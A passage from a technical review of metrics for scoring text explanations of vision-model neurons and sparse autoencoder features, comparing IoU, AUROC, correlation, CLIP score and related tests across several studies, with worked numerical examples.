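Editing real photographs is another way to test for misleading context. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the object named in an explanation while keeping the rest of the scene, which shows whether the feature needs that object. For one neuron labelled "volcano" and another labelled "steam train", removing the object reduced the activation to almost zero. The editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves artefacts, so the evaluator has to check the edited images before interpreting a change in activation.

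## Tests of the metrics on labels and features with known answers

A low score can mean that either the explanation or the metric is bad. To tell which, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. Oikarinen and colleagues damaged correct labels on purpose and checked whether each metric's score fell. They also checked whether each metric could pick out the correct concept for features such as the output neurons of a classifier.

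### Deleting and adding labels

The two label tests generalize the "dog" and "animal" errors from the pet example. Both start with a feature and the concept vector of its correct explanation, which is 1 for every input that contains the concept and 0 for every other input.

- **The missing-labels test** changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half. The result imitates an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a feature that responds to all cats.
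- **The extra-labels test** keeps every 1 and changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s as before. This imitates an explanation that is too generic.

Either change makes the explanation worse, so the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1, then measure the share of features for which its score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes only if this share is above 90% on both tests, for both real and idealised features.

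The real features come from eight settings: the output neurons of a vision transformer and a ResNet-18, hidden neurons of the same ResNet-18 and of a ResNet-50, two sets of features trained to detect bird attributes, and the output neurons of two versions of GPT-2. The idealised features are simulated and match their concept exactly. Each is active on 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of inputs.

| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, idealised | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, idealised |
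|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| AUPRC, activation as truth | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| AUROC, activation as truth | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60% |
| AUROC, concept as truth | 52.8% | 60% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 60% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |
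| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% |

Five of the 18 metrics pass the tests: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC with activation as truth. Recall fails the extra-labels test completely, because adding labels can never lower it. Correlation passes on the full data but fails on a top-and-random sample, which contains too few of the inputs that could show that an explanation is too generic.

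A metric can get a rate near 50% from noise alone. Randomly deleting labels doesn't change precision on average, but precision may rise or fall slightly in any one trial. It fell for 45.7% of the real features.

Changing the cut-off from 0.001 affects the failing metrics' rates more than whether they fail. On the output neurons of a vision transformer, AUROC with the concept as truth had a missing-labels rate of 21% at 0.001, 78% at 0.0001 and 4% at 0.01. IoU's rate stayed between 92% and 97% throughout. So this AUROC often falls when labels are missing, but by so little that other sources of error could easily hide the drop.

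Random deletions are also a crude model of real mistakes, which depend on meaning. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet with real subcategories and broader categories from WordNet. IoU still passed, at 91.6% for missing labels and 99.8% for extra ones. The same metrics passed as with random labels, and the researchers call the two sets of results essentially identical, but some rates changed a lot. For AUROC with activation as truth, the extra-labels rate rose from 17% to 52%.

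### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, 50 of which contain the concept, and a feature is active on exactly those 50. Accuracy, the share of images on which feature and label agree, is 100%. Removing 25 of the 50 correct labels lowers accuracy to 99.95%, and adding 50 wrong ones instead lowers it to 99.9%. Accuracy barely changes because most of the score comes from the 49,950 images with neither the concept nor any activation.

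IoU does not count those images. It falls to 25/50 = 0.5 in the first case and to 50/100 = 0.5 in the second, and neither value would change if the dataset were ten times larger. Correlation falls to about 0.71 in both cases.

The two versions of AUROC and the mean activation difference are diluted in the same way as accuracy, but each by only one of the two kinds of error. Each has a rate of 60% in the table on the test it fails, because it detects the damage at the three highest activation frequencies but misses it at 0.1% and 0.01%.

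The real features show the same pattern. In the two bird settings, where every attribute occurs in at least 5% of the images, the mean activation difference and both versions of AUROC have rates above 90% on both tests. A single ImageNet class covers only 0.1% of the images. AUROC with the concept as truth averages 52.8% over all eight settings, with 100% in the bird settings and 21% to 50% in the other six. Evaluators therefore have less reason to avoid AUROC when they know a concept is common. The failures matter much more for sparse autoencoders, whose latents usually activate rarely.

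### When IoU misses deleted labels

On the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, IoU's missing-labels rate was only 56.8%, below its average. Oikarinen and colleagues don't discuss the cause, but an activation threshold that is too strict would produce this result.

Suppose a class has 100 images and the threshold leaves only four of them active. The IoU is 4/100 = 0.04. After the deletion, about 50 labels remain. If two of the four active images keep their labels, the IoU falls slightly to 2/52 = 0.038. If three keep them, it rises to 3/51 = 0.059. Whether the score falls is therefore close to a coin toss. Recall's rate of 95.7% in the same setting fits this account. With four or five active images, all of them would keep their labels by chance in about 3% to 6% of cases, leaving recall unchanged.

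More generally, suppose the active inputs are a share p of the data and all lie within a concept that covers a larger share q. The IoU is then p/q. Deleting half the labels at random reduces the intersection to p/2 and the union to (p + q)/2, so the IoU becomes p/(p + q). For Network Dissection's usual p of 0.5% and a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the IoU falls from 0.100 to 0.091. That is a loss of 0.009, compared with 0.5 when the feature mask is as large as the concept. Whether IoU passes the test therefore depends on whether the threshold makes the mask roughly as large as the concept.

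A smaller problem is that nobody knows the correct concepts for the hidden neurons, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU as the correct one. This gives IoU an advantage in two of the eight settings.

### Picking out a known concept

The second test measures whether correct explanations score higher than incorrect ones. An image classifier with 1,000 output neurons and 1,000 class names has a million neuron-name pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. Oikarinen and colleagues score every pair with a metric, rank the pairs by score and compute the AUPRC of the ranking. The AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and close to 0 if the scores are random.

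The averages cover ten settings according to the text, appendix and detailed results of their paper, although one caption gives eight. The table below shows these averages and the results for three of the ImageNet settings. The tests in the last two columns include 400 more neurons for broader categories and add those categories as candidate names.

| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes | With broader categories | With broader categories, SigLIP labels |
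|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.703 |
| AUPRC, activation as truth | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.751 |
| IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.699 |
| AUROC, activation as truth | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 | 0.693 |
| AUROC, concept as truth | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.544 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.127 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.576 |

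Even recall scores almost perfectly on this test when all the wrong names are other single classes. Its score falls to 0.083 when the candidates include "dog" and "animal" as well as the names of breeds, because every broader category that contains the right class also gets a recall of 1. Nearly any metric can therefore pass a test that only requires telling a correct class name from a random one, as in the check of the *CoSy* scores.

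Replacing the human labels with SigLIP's predictions lowers the result for correlation by 0.24, more than the gap between correlation and IoU in any column. The result for recall rises, possibly because SigLIP misses many instances of broad categories, so those categories no longer all score 1. Correlation is the best metric on average, but AUPRC comes first in all three ImageNet and scene-classifier settings with SigLIP labels. An evaluator without human labels therefore has less reason to choose correlation over AUPRC than the averages suggest.

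The test pools the pairs from all neurons, so it also rewards metrics whose scores are comparable between neurons. The mean activation difference has no common scale across neurons here, so it could rank the names correctly for each neuron and still do badly in the pooled list. Its low result is therefore stronger evidence against using it to compare features than against using it to choose between two explanations of one feature.

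Cosine similarity comes second on average, with 0.867, but it is very sensitive to constant offsets in the activations, which have no bearing on what a feature responds to. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the features in one bird model, its result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other metric changed. They prefer correlation because it subtracts the mean first.

Combining two metrics with opposite weaknesses can compensate for both. On ImageNet with broader categories and human labels, the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs scored 0.898, while the individual AUROCs scored 0.714 and 0.812. The harmonic mean also passed both idealised label tests. On the hidden neurons of a ResNet-50, however, its missing-labels rate was 89%, just short of a pass. Oikarinen and colleagues want a more thorough study before anyone relies on such combinations.

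They also say that a metric that fails the label tests should not be used alone, and that one that passes may still be poor for other reasons. They trust the ranking on known concepts less than the label tests, because output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. They tested no latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so for SAEs the argument rests on the idealised features and on how rarely latents activate.

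### IoU on top-activating images

The IoU that passed these tests covers the whole dataset, including every input on which the feature is inactive. The mask IoU that Zhang and colleagues computed for SAE features uses only the feature's top five images, and Oikarinen and colleagues did not test that version. The following argument is an inference from how the two scores work.

Suppose a feature responds to birds in flight and is active on 40 patches in each of 100 images. The segmenter marks 50 patches per bird, including those 40. Another 100 images show perched birds of the same size, and the feature is inactive on them.

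| Explanation | IoU on the top five images | IoU pooled over all images |
|---|---|---|
| bird in flight | 40/50 = 0.80 | 4,000/5,000 = 0.80 |
| bird | 40/50 = 0.80 | 4,000/10,000 = 0.40 |

The generic explanation loses half its score when the metric uses all images, but loses nothing when it uses only the top five, because the perched birds that contradict the explanation are outside those five. The extra-labels test would also leave the top-five score unchanged if each label covered a whole image. All five images already contain the concept, so every added label would go to an image outside the sample.

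The CLIP score has this weakness too, since it compares the text with the same few images. Both scores therefore behave like recall. They measure whether the concept is present where the feature is strongly active, but not whether the feature is active where the concept is present. Mask IoU retains some precision within each image, which is why "railway scene" scored badly for the feature along the rails. But it only checks location within those images, so it can't detect that the feature is inactive on another image with rails.

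Using only top images also makes it harder to detect explanations that are too narrow. If a feature responds to cat faces and car fronts, but its five strongest images all show cats, "cat face" can get a perfect IoU. Random deletion would probably remove at least one label among the five images, but a real omission, such as the car fronts here, can lie entirely outside them.

An evaluator could restore the missing evidence by running the segmenter on a random sample of images and adding those in which it finds the concept. Any of these images in which the feature does not activate would then count as an error, as it does in the pooled IoU.

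### Matching latents to human annotations

Another way to get known answers is to start with concepts that people have annotated and look for the features that represent them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They test whether a latent that agrees with a set of labels, as measured by F1 or IoU, responds to the labelled attribute itself. They don't score text explanations.

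The labels come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero. The simplest method matches each attribute to the latent with the highest F1. Because an SAE may split one concept over several latents, Klotz and colleagues also build groups of up to three latents by default, and count a group as active when any member is.

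Suppose there are eight images, and images 1 to 4 show a striped belly. Latent A is active on images 1 and 2, and latent B is active on images 3, 4 and 5.

1. A has an F1 of 0.67 and B has 0.57, so the procedure picks A.
2. It removes images 1 and 2 from the target, which leaves images 3 and 4.
3. B fits the remaining target best, with an F1 of 0.80, so it joins the group.
4. The group is active on images 1 to 5 and has an F1 of 0.89 with the original labels. The procedure stops when another latent would not raise this value.

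The groups matched the annotations better than single latents did across the SAE types compared. Scoring latents one at a time can therefore understate how well an SAE captures a concept, because a latent that represents only half of a split concept gets a mediocre IoU even when the SAE as a whole has captured it.

The annotations are imperfect. For the attribute "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the matched latents were labeled negative because the orange was on the bird's underside. The latents seem to represent orange plumage anywhere on the bird, and the annotations have no single label for that. For a striped breast, one top image showed the stripes but was mislabeled. A low match can therefore come from problems with the labels as well as with the latent.

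### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A latent can match a label well because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues describe a latent matched to "sports ball". All four of its top images were about tennis, and one had no visible ball.

To detect such cases, they made pairs of images with Flux2, an image-editing model. In each of synCUB's 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, such as a solid breast pattern to a spotted one, while the pose and background stay the same. In each of synCOCO's 2,534 pairs, one kind of object disappears from a scene.

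TAPAScore measures whether the matched latents change in the right direction between the original and edited photographs in each pair. Suppose an edit replaces a solid breast with a striped one in 100 photographs. The latents for "striped" switch on in 30 pairs and off in 5, a net change of +0.25. Those for "solid" switch on in 10 and off in 20, a net change of −0.10. The score is 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35. Latents that respond only to the background would score about zero, however well they match the labels.

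Matching and TAPAScore often disagreed. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of the bird images, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all SAE configurations, the two scores were positively correlated on the birds. On the COCO scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. A feature that agrees well with labels on ordinary photographs, even by a metric that passes both label tests, therefore does not necessarily respond to the concept itself.

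Klotz and colleagues also checked whether the edits disturbed latents matched to attributes that should have stayed the same. On average, these latents changed state in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The researchers consider these rates low, but 21% is considerable for an edit meant to alter a single attribute. The editing model may have caused some of these changes.

The pairs needed a lot of checking. People rejected 36% of the 2,504 object removals that an automatic classifier had accepted, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs that the classifier had flagged, and a blind check suggests that about 10% of the others are faulty. Edited or generated images used to score explanations are likely to contain errors on this scale unless people inspect them.

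The same pairs could test a text explanation directly. If the explanation is "striped breast", the feature's activation should rise when stripes appear and barely change when the beak changes shape.

### Trained autoencoders against random ones

A metric meant to measure how interpretable an SAE is should score a trained SAE better than an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an SAE that still had its random initial weights and with purely random activations. Their matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero.

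Three existing metrics did worse. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's strongly activating images are to one another, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from random ones on either dataset. A second metric, which trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes, failed only on the bird dataset. A third, which measures how well the SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original embeddings, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. It may still measure preserved structure well, but it is unsuitable as evidence of interpretability.

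Even the matching score needs a baseline. An untrained SAE matches the annotations better as its dictionary grows from 128 to 4,096 latents, because the search has more candidates. The same selection effect inflates Network Dissection's best IoU out of 1,197 concepts. Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's score to correct for the number of candidates in larger dictionaries.

Chiaburu and colleagues come closer to testing text explanations, which the random baselines do not test. They score explanations by the correlation between real activations and those that a language model predicts from captions of image regions. When they shuffled the captions as a control, the average correlation fell from 0.354 to −0.014, so the score depends on what the images show.

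They also asked people to predict activations, as the language model had, for two features, one for branches and one for water. The model tended to predict well on the same images as people did, with a correlation of 0.62. This estimate comes from only 14 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. Every SAE's reconstructions accounted for at least 89% of the variance in its inputs, but the average explanation score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and was not strongly correlated with any other metric they computed, including the monosemanticity score. They conclude that no single metric of this kind is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable. Some of the disagreement may come from the captions, which leave out visual detail, and from the mix of top and random images in the sample.

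Shuffling the captions removes nearly all the information the predictor could use, so almost any working score would fall sharply. A stricter control would keep the captions and replace "branches" with a close but wrong explanation, such as "leaves" or "trees".

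## Four metrics applied to the same features

Most features have no known correct explanation, but a researcher can still score the same explanations with several metrics and check whether the same ones score best. Ferrando and colleagues did this in 2026 with four metrics and three explanation methods, on SAE features from the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. The same method comes out best on most of the metrics, but its lead over the others varies by metric, and so does the best choice of what to show the explainer.

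### Three explanation methods, four scores

The SAEs are trained on activations from a middle layer of each encoder and, for Gemma 3's encoder, also from a layer three quarters of the way through. At most 25 latents can be active at any patch. The multimodal model that contains the encoder also writes the explanations, in one of three ways.

- **Top images.** The model sees the feature's five top-activating images, either with the inactive patches hidden (masks) or with a green overlay on the active ones (heatmaps).
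- **Steering.** The model sees a blank white image while the researchers add the feature's direction to the encoder's activations, at a strength they chose on 500 validation features.
- **Combined.** The model sees the five top images, and the researchers add the feature's direction to the activations for these as well.

For the branch feature whose top images had produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", the combined method gave "Flowering tree branch".

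Ferrando and colleagues compute IoU and the CLIP score on the feature's top five images in the ImageNet test set. They use SAM 2 to segment the regions for IoU and the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP for the CLIP score. For the synthetic activation score and AUROC, they use images generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each set of images is used for two scores, so an unrepresentative set can distort both.

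The researchers report averages over features for the other three metrics but not for AUROC, which suggests that they pool the images of all features before ranking them. A pooled AUROC can be low because the features differ in scale, even if every explanation is right. Suppose one feature has an activation of 0.2 on its generated image and 0 on its control, and another has 5 and 1. Each feature alone has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 3/4 because the generated image at 0.2 ranks below the control at 1.

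### Agreement at the middle layers

These are the scores at the middle layers when the explainer receives masked images. Steering uses no top images, so masking does not affect its scores.

| Encoder | Method | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 3 | Top images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 | Combined | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
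| InternVL3 | Steering | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| InternVL3 | Top images | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3 | Combined | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |

The combined method is best or tied for best in every column. Steering's explanations also tended to improve on all four metrics when Ferrando and colleagues used a larger explainer, replacing Gemma's 4-billion-parameter language model with the 12- and 27-billion versions.

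The metrics agree slightly less in a third comparison. The researchers kept only top-image explanations worded similarly to the steering explanation of the same feature. The closer the match they required, the higher the remaining explanations scored, except on the CLIP score for Gemma 3.

### A different winner at the later layer

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the combined method performs best across all models, layers and metrics. Their results for Gemma 3's later layer contradict this, even with masked images:

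| Method | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.204 | 0.773 | 1.473 | 0.182 |
| Top images | 0.194 | 0.782 | 1.453 | 0.188 |
| Combined | 0.196 | 0.810 | 1.691 | 0.190 |

Steering has the highest IoU but the lowest AUROC and CLIP score. Synthetic activation and AUROC use the same generated images, but steering ranks second on synthetic activation, ahead of top images, while top images rank second on AUROC.

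If the explainer receives heatmaps, the claim also fails at the middle layers, because the combined method's IoU is 0.203 for both encoders, below steering's 0.211 and 0.220.

Steering may do well on IoU because its explanations often describe backgrounds and textures, which cover large regions. The feature masks are also large because they include every patch with an activation above zero. Confirming this would take more than the averages, for example a breakdown of IoU by the size of the marked region.

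### Masked images or heatmaps for the explainer

Giving the explainer heatmaps instead of masked images raises some scores and lowers others. The table shows the change in each score.

| Encoder and layer | Method | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | Top images | −0.013 | +0.068 | +0.034 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3, middle | Combined | −0.013 | +0.050 | +0.044 | −0.004 |
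| Gemma 3, later | Top images | −0.008 | +0.075 | +0.156 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 3, later | Combined | −0.013 | +0.098 | +0.465 | −0.004 |
| InternVL3, middle | Top images | −0.023 | +0.007 | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| InternVL3, middle | Combined | −0.025 | +0.010 | −0.002 | −0.008 |

IoU and the CLIP score fall in all six comparisons, and AUROC rises in all six. A researcher would choose masks if they relied on IoU but heatmaps if they relied on AUROC.

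Part of the reason is probably that each metric favors explanations made from material similar to what it uses for scoring. The CLIP score compares the text with masked images, so it favors an explainer that was given only the active patches. AUROC uses images from a generator, which draws whole scenes, so it favors an explainer that was given whole scenes.

The higher AUROC could come from a better explanation or a worse one. Patches on a black background can be hard to recognise, so an explainer that sees the full picture may identify the concept more accurately. But it may also mention things that merely accompany the concept. A prompt that includes them produces images closer to the feature's top images, which could raise the activation even though the explanation is worse.

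### Backgrounds explained as animals

Ferrando and colleagues found direct evidence of the second problem when they tested for contextual bias. For the 300 features with the largest IoU gap between steering and top images, they had Gemma 3 27B label each explanation "background", "animal" or "other". The table shows how many features had a steering explanation labelled "background" and an explanation from another method labelled "animal".

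| Encoder | Explainer input | Top images | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
| Gemma 3 | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 116 (38.7%) |
| InternVL3 | Masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3 | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The paper reports 47.7% for Gemma 3 with heatmaps and top images, but the count is 125 of 300, which is 41.7%. It gives the correct percentage for the same count with InternVL3. The paper compares 47.7% with 38.6% to argue that the combined method reduces the bias, but the real difference is nine features, or three percentage points. Hiding the inactive patches reduces the bias far more.

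The researchers also count zero such errors for steering, but only because they use steering's own "background" labels to judge the other methods. The table doesn't count the reverse error, where steering describes a background but the feature responds to an animal. This error is plausible because adding a direction at every position could make an object look like a pattern that fills the image. The explainer can also invent content. Without steering, Gemma 3 27B described the blank white image as a stylised bird in flight.

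The rate of the bias is unknown. If it affected only 125 of the 7,690 live features in Gemma's middle-layer SAE, the rate would be under 2%, but it could be much higher if many biased explanations have a smaller IoU gap. To estimate it, people could judge a random sample of features using images with and without the animal.

Generated images can expose contextual bias. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature whose top images almost all show spiders. Several methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but images generated from those labels activated it only weakly. Images generated from "spider web" activated it strongly, and one of its top images showed a web with no spider. The weak activation exposed the error, presumably because the generated spiders often lacked webs. The same test would miss a branch feature mislabelled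 as a bird if the generator usually places that bird on a branch.

They address this by showing the explainer contrastive images. For each top image, they find the most similar image, by CLIP embedding, that activates the feature less than average. For the spider-web feature, these contrastive images contain spiders and insects but no webs. Their labelling method, CSP, subtracts the part of each top image's embedding that points in the same direction as its contrastive image's embedding, then selects the label closest to what remains. This can remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat, and CSP produced the label "elephant tree", a plant. Subtracting half as much changed the label to "African elephant".

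### What counts as zero

An average IoU of 0.204 and an AUROC of 0.691 can't be compared directly, because an uninformative explanation would score differently on each metric. Ferrando and colleagues measured baseline scores for both, using 1,000 features in Gemma's middle layer. They also steered with random vectors of matched length and with the directions of other, randomly chosen features, then scored the resulting explanations as if they belonged to the original features.

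| Source of the explanation | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another feature's direction | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |
| Random vector | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Steering | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Top images (masks) | 0.206 | 0.740 | 0.365 | 0.190 |
| Combined (masks) | 0.209 | 0.806 | 0.518 | 0.193 |

All four metrics put the two controls last. To compare the sizes of the gaps, set the random vector's score to 0 and the combined method's score to 1:

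rescaled score = (score − random) / (combined − random)

For steering's IoU, this is (0.204 − 0.149) / (0.209 − 0.149) = 0.055/0.060 = 0.92. The next table gives the other values, and the values when the other features' directions are used as the zero point.

| Method | Zero point | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Random vector | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
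| Steering | Another feature | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Top images | Random vector | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Top images | Another feature | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Steering achieves almost all of the combined method's improvement over random vectors when measured by IoU, about two thirds by AUROC and synthetic activation, and half by CLIP score. Steering may identify the right region nearly as well as the combined method but be worse at identifying what is in it. Alternatively, IoU may be unable to distinguish between explanations that are all roughly right, as Gu and colleagues' results on birds also suggest.

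The CLIP result is sensitive to rounding and to the choice of zero point. The range from random vector to combined method is only 0.014, so with scores rounded to three decimals, steering's rescaled score could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57. Changing the zero point raises it from 0.50 to 0.78. Of the two controls, random vectors have a higher CLIP score and IoU than explanations of other features. This may be because steering with a random vector produces vague descriptions that fit most images a little, while another feature's explanation names something specific that is absent.

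For AUROC, both controls fall below the theoretical chance level of 0.5, as random class names did in *CoSy*, possibly because ImageNet photographs, on which the SAE was trained, activate an arbitrary feature slightly more than generated images do. If so, the measured control is a better zero point than 0.5. Using 0.5 instead would lower steering's rescaled score from 0.69 to 0.62.

The upper end of the scale is arbitrary too. The combined method is only the best of three, so a score of 1 does not mean that the explanations are correct. Descriptions written and checked by people would be a better upper end, because they would show how high each metric can go with its segmenter or generator.

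### The same IoU against two baselines

In Zhang and colleagues' study, explanations scored an IoU of about 0.005 on random images. An IoU of 0.204 is about 40 times this chance level and 37% higher than 0.149.

The random-image baseline is so low mainly because a sparse feature is inactive on most random images. Suppose an explanation has an IoU of 0.2 on every image that activates the feature and 0 on all others, and 2.5% of random images activate the feature. The average IoU over random images is then 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005.

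The random-direction baseline keeps the feature's top images and replaces its explanation. The feature is active on many patches in those images, so almost any large region overlaps with it. If the feature is active on 25% of the patches and the segmenter marks an unrelated 40%, the expected overlap is 10% of the patches and the union is 55%, which gives an IoU of about 0.18.

Only the random-direction baseline is relevant to the quality of an explanation. Compared with that baseline, an IoU near 0.2 is mostly overlap that a wrong explanation would also get. The studies used different models and SAEs, so the exact ratio between the two baselines means little.

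### Cut-offs as filters

Researchers also use scores to decide which features to keep. To map what Gemma's middle-layer SAE had learned, Ferrando and colleagues first ranked each feature's three explanations on each metric and chose the one with the lowest total rank. They then applied their cut-offs of 0.2 for IoU and 0.3 for synthetic activation, which left about 5,000 of 7,690 features.

The vote counts each set of images twice, because IoU and the CLIP score both use the top images, while AUROC and synthetic activation both use the generated ones. If the generator depicts an explanation incorrectly, two of the four votes go against that explanation.

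The IoU cut-off is only 0.05 above the average for random vectors, so some wrong explanations will pass it. The activation cut-off is far above the random average of 0.008 and should reject most of them, but it doesn't transfer to other SAEs. For InternVL3, even the combined method averages about 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.3 would probably remove most features. At Gemma's later layer, where the averages are 1.45 or more, the same cut-off would remove far fewer.

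The choice of filter also affects which features appear on the map. A feature for blur or perspective can have a correct explanation and still fail on IoU because the segmenter finds no clear region for it. An IoU filter then removes the feature for a reason unrelated to the SAE. Keeping only features on which steering and top images agree discards the cases of contextual bias in which steering gave the correct explanation.

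A cut-off relative to each feature's baseline would avoid some of these problems. The evaluator could score 100 other features' explanations on the same images and keep a feature only if its own explanation beats at least 95 of them. A feature that fills the frame might have an IoU of 0.25 with its own explanation and 0.24 with a typical wrong one. It would pass the fixed cut-off of 0.2 but probably fail the relative one. A small feature with an IoU of 0.12, where wrong explanations get 0.01, would fail the fixed cut-off but probably pass the relative one. The segmenter would have to run 100 times as often, but testing a sample of features would be enough to see how much the choice of cut-off matters.

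### Other studies with several metrics

Bouanani and colleagues scored four labelling methods on 200 units in each of two ResNets and two SAEs trained on CLIP. They measured AUROC on generated images, correlation with SigLIP's predictions on real images, and the mean activation on generated images as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on real ones. Using a percentage removes the arbitrary scale of the synthetic activation score, but a single extreme image can still set the maximum. SemanticLens picks the label closest to the average CLIP embedding of the top images, and CSP extends it. Oikarinen and Weng designed the fourth method, Linear Explanations, for weighted concepts. The table shows averages over the four models, with ImageNet-21k class names as candidate labels.

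| Labelling method | Activation, % of maximum | AUROC | Simulation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7 | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5 | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| CSP | 40.9 | 0.87 | 0.242 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1 | 0.87 | 0.276 |

The first three methods rank in the same order on all three metrics. Linear Explanations comes third by activation, ties for first by AUROC and leads by correlation. Bouanani and colleagues point out that it fits labels to the full range of activations, which the correlation also measures. INVERT may have a similar advantage on AUROC, which it maximises. A labelling method's score is therefore more informative when the metric differs from the method's objective.

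The gaps in AUROC and correlation are small compared with the uncertainty. Even the largest gap in correlation, 0.043 between Linear Explanations and SemanticLens, is only slightly larger than the standard errors of the two scores (0.040 and 0.037). A paired test could still detect a difference because every method labelled the same units, but the researchers report paired tests only for activation, where CSP's lead is significant.

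Chiaburu and colleagues correlated metrics across 27 SAE configurations rather than explanation methods. The configuration with the highest average simulation correlation, 0.43, had the second-lowest monosemanticity score, 0.001. The configuration with the highest monosemanticity score, 0.106, had an average simulation correlation of 0.16. But these are averages over whole SAEs, and two metrics could rank the SAEs differently while ranking the features within each one similarly.

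The reverse can happen as well, which limits what Ferrando and colleagues' averages can prove. Take two explanation methods, A and B, and two features:

| | IoU, A | IoU, B | AUROC, A | AUROC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Feature 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Both averages favour method A, but the metrics rank the explanations of each feature differently. Anyone deciding whether to trust the explanation of a particular feature needs correlations between the metrics across features. The closest figures are the weak correlations Bykov and colleagues found between IoU and AUROC, but those were calculated across candidate labels for the same neuron. Ferrando and colleagues have four scores for each of thousands of features, enough to calculate the correlations for all six pairs of metrics, but they report only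 the averages.
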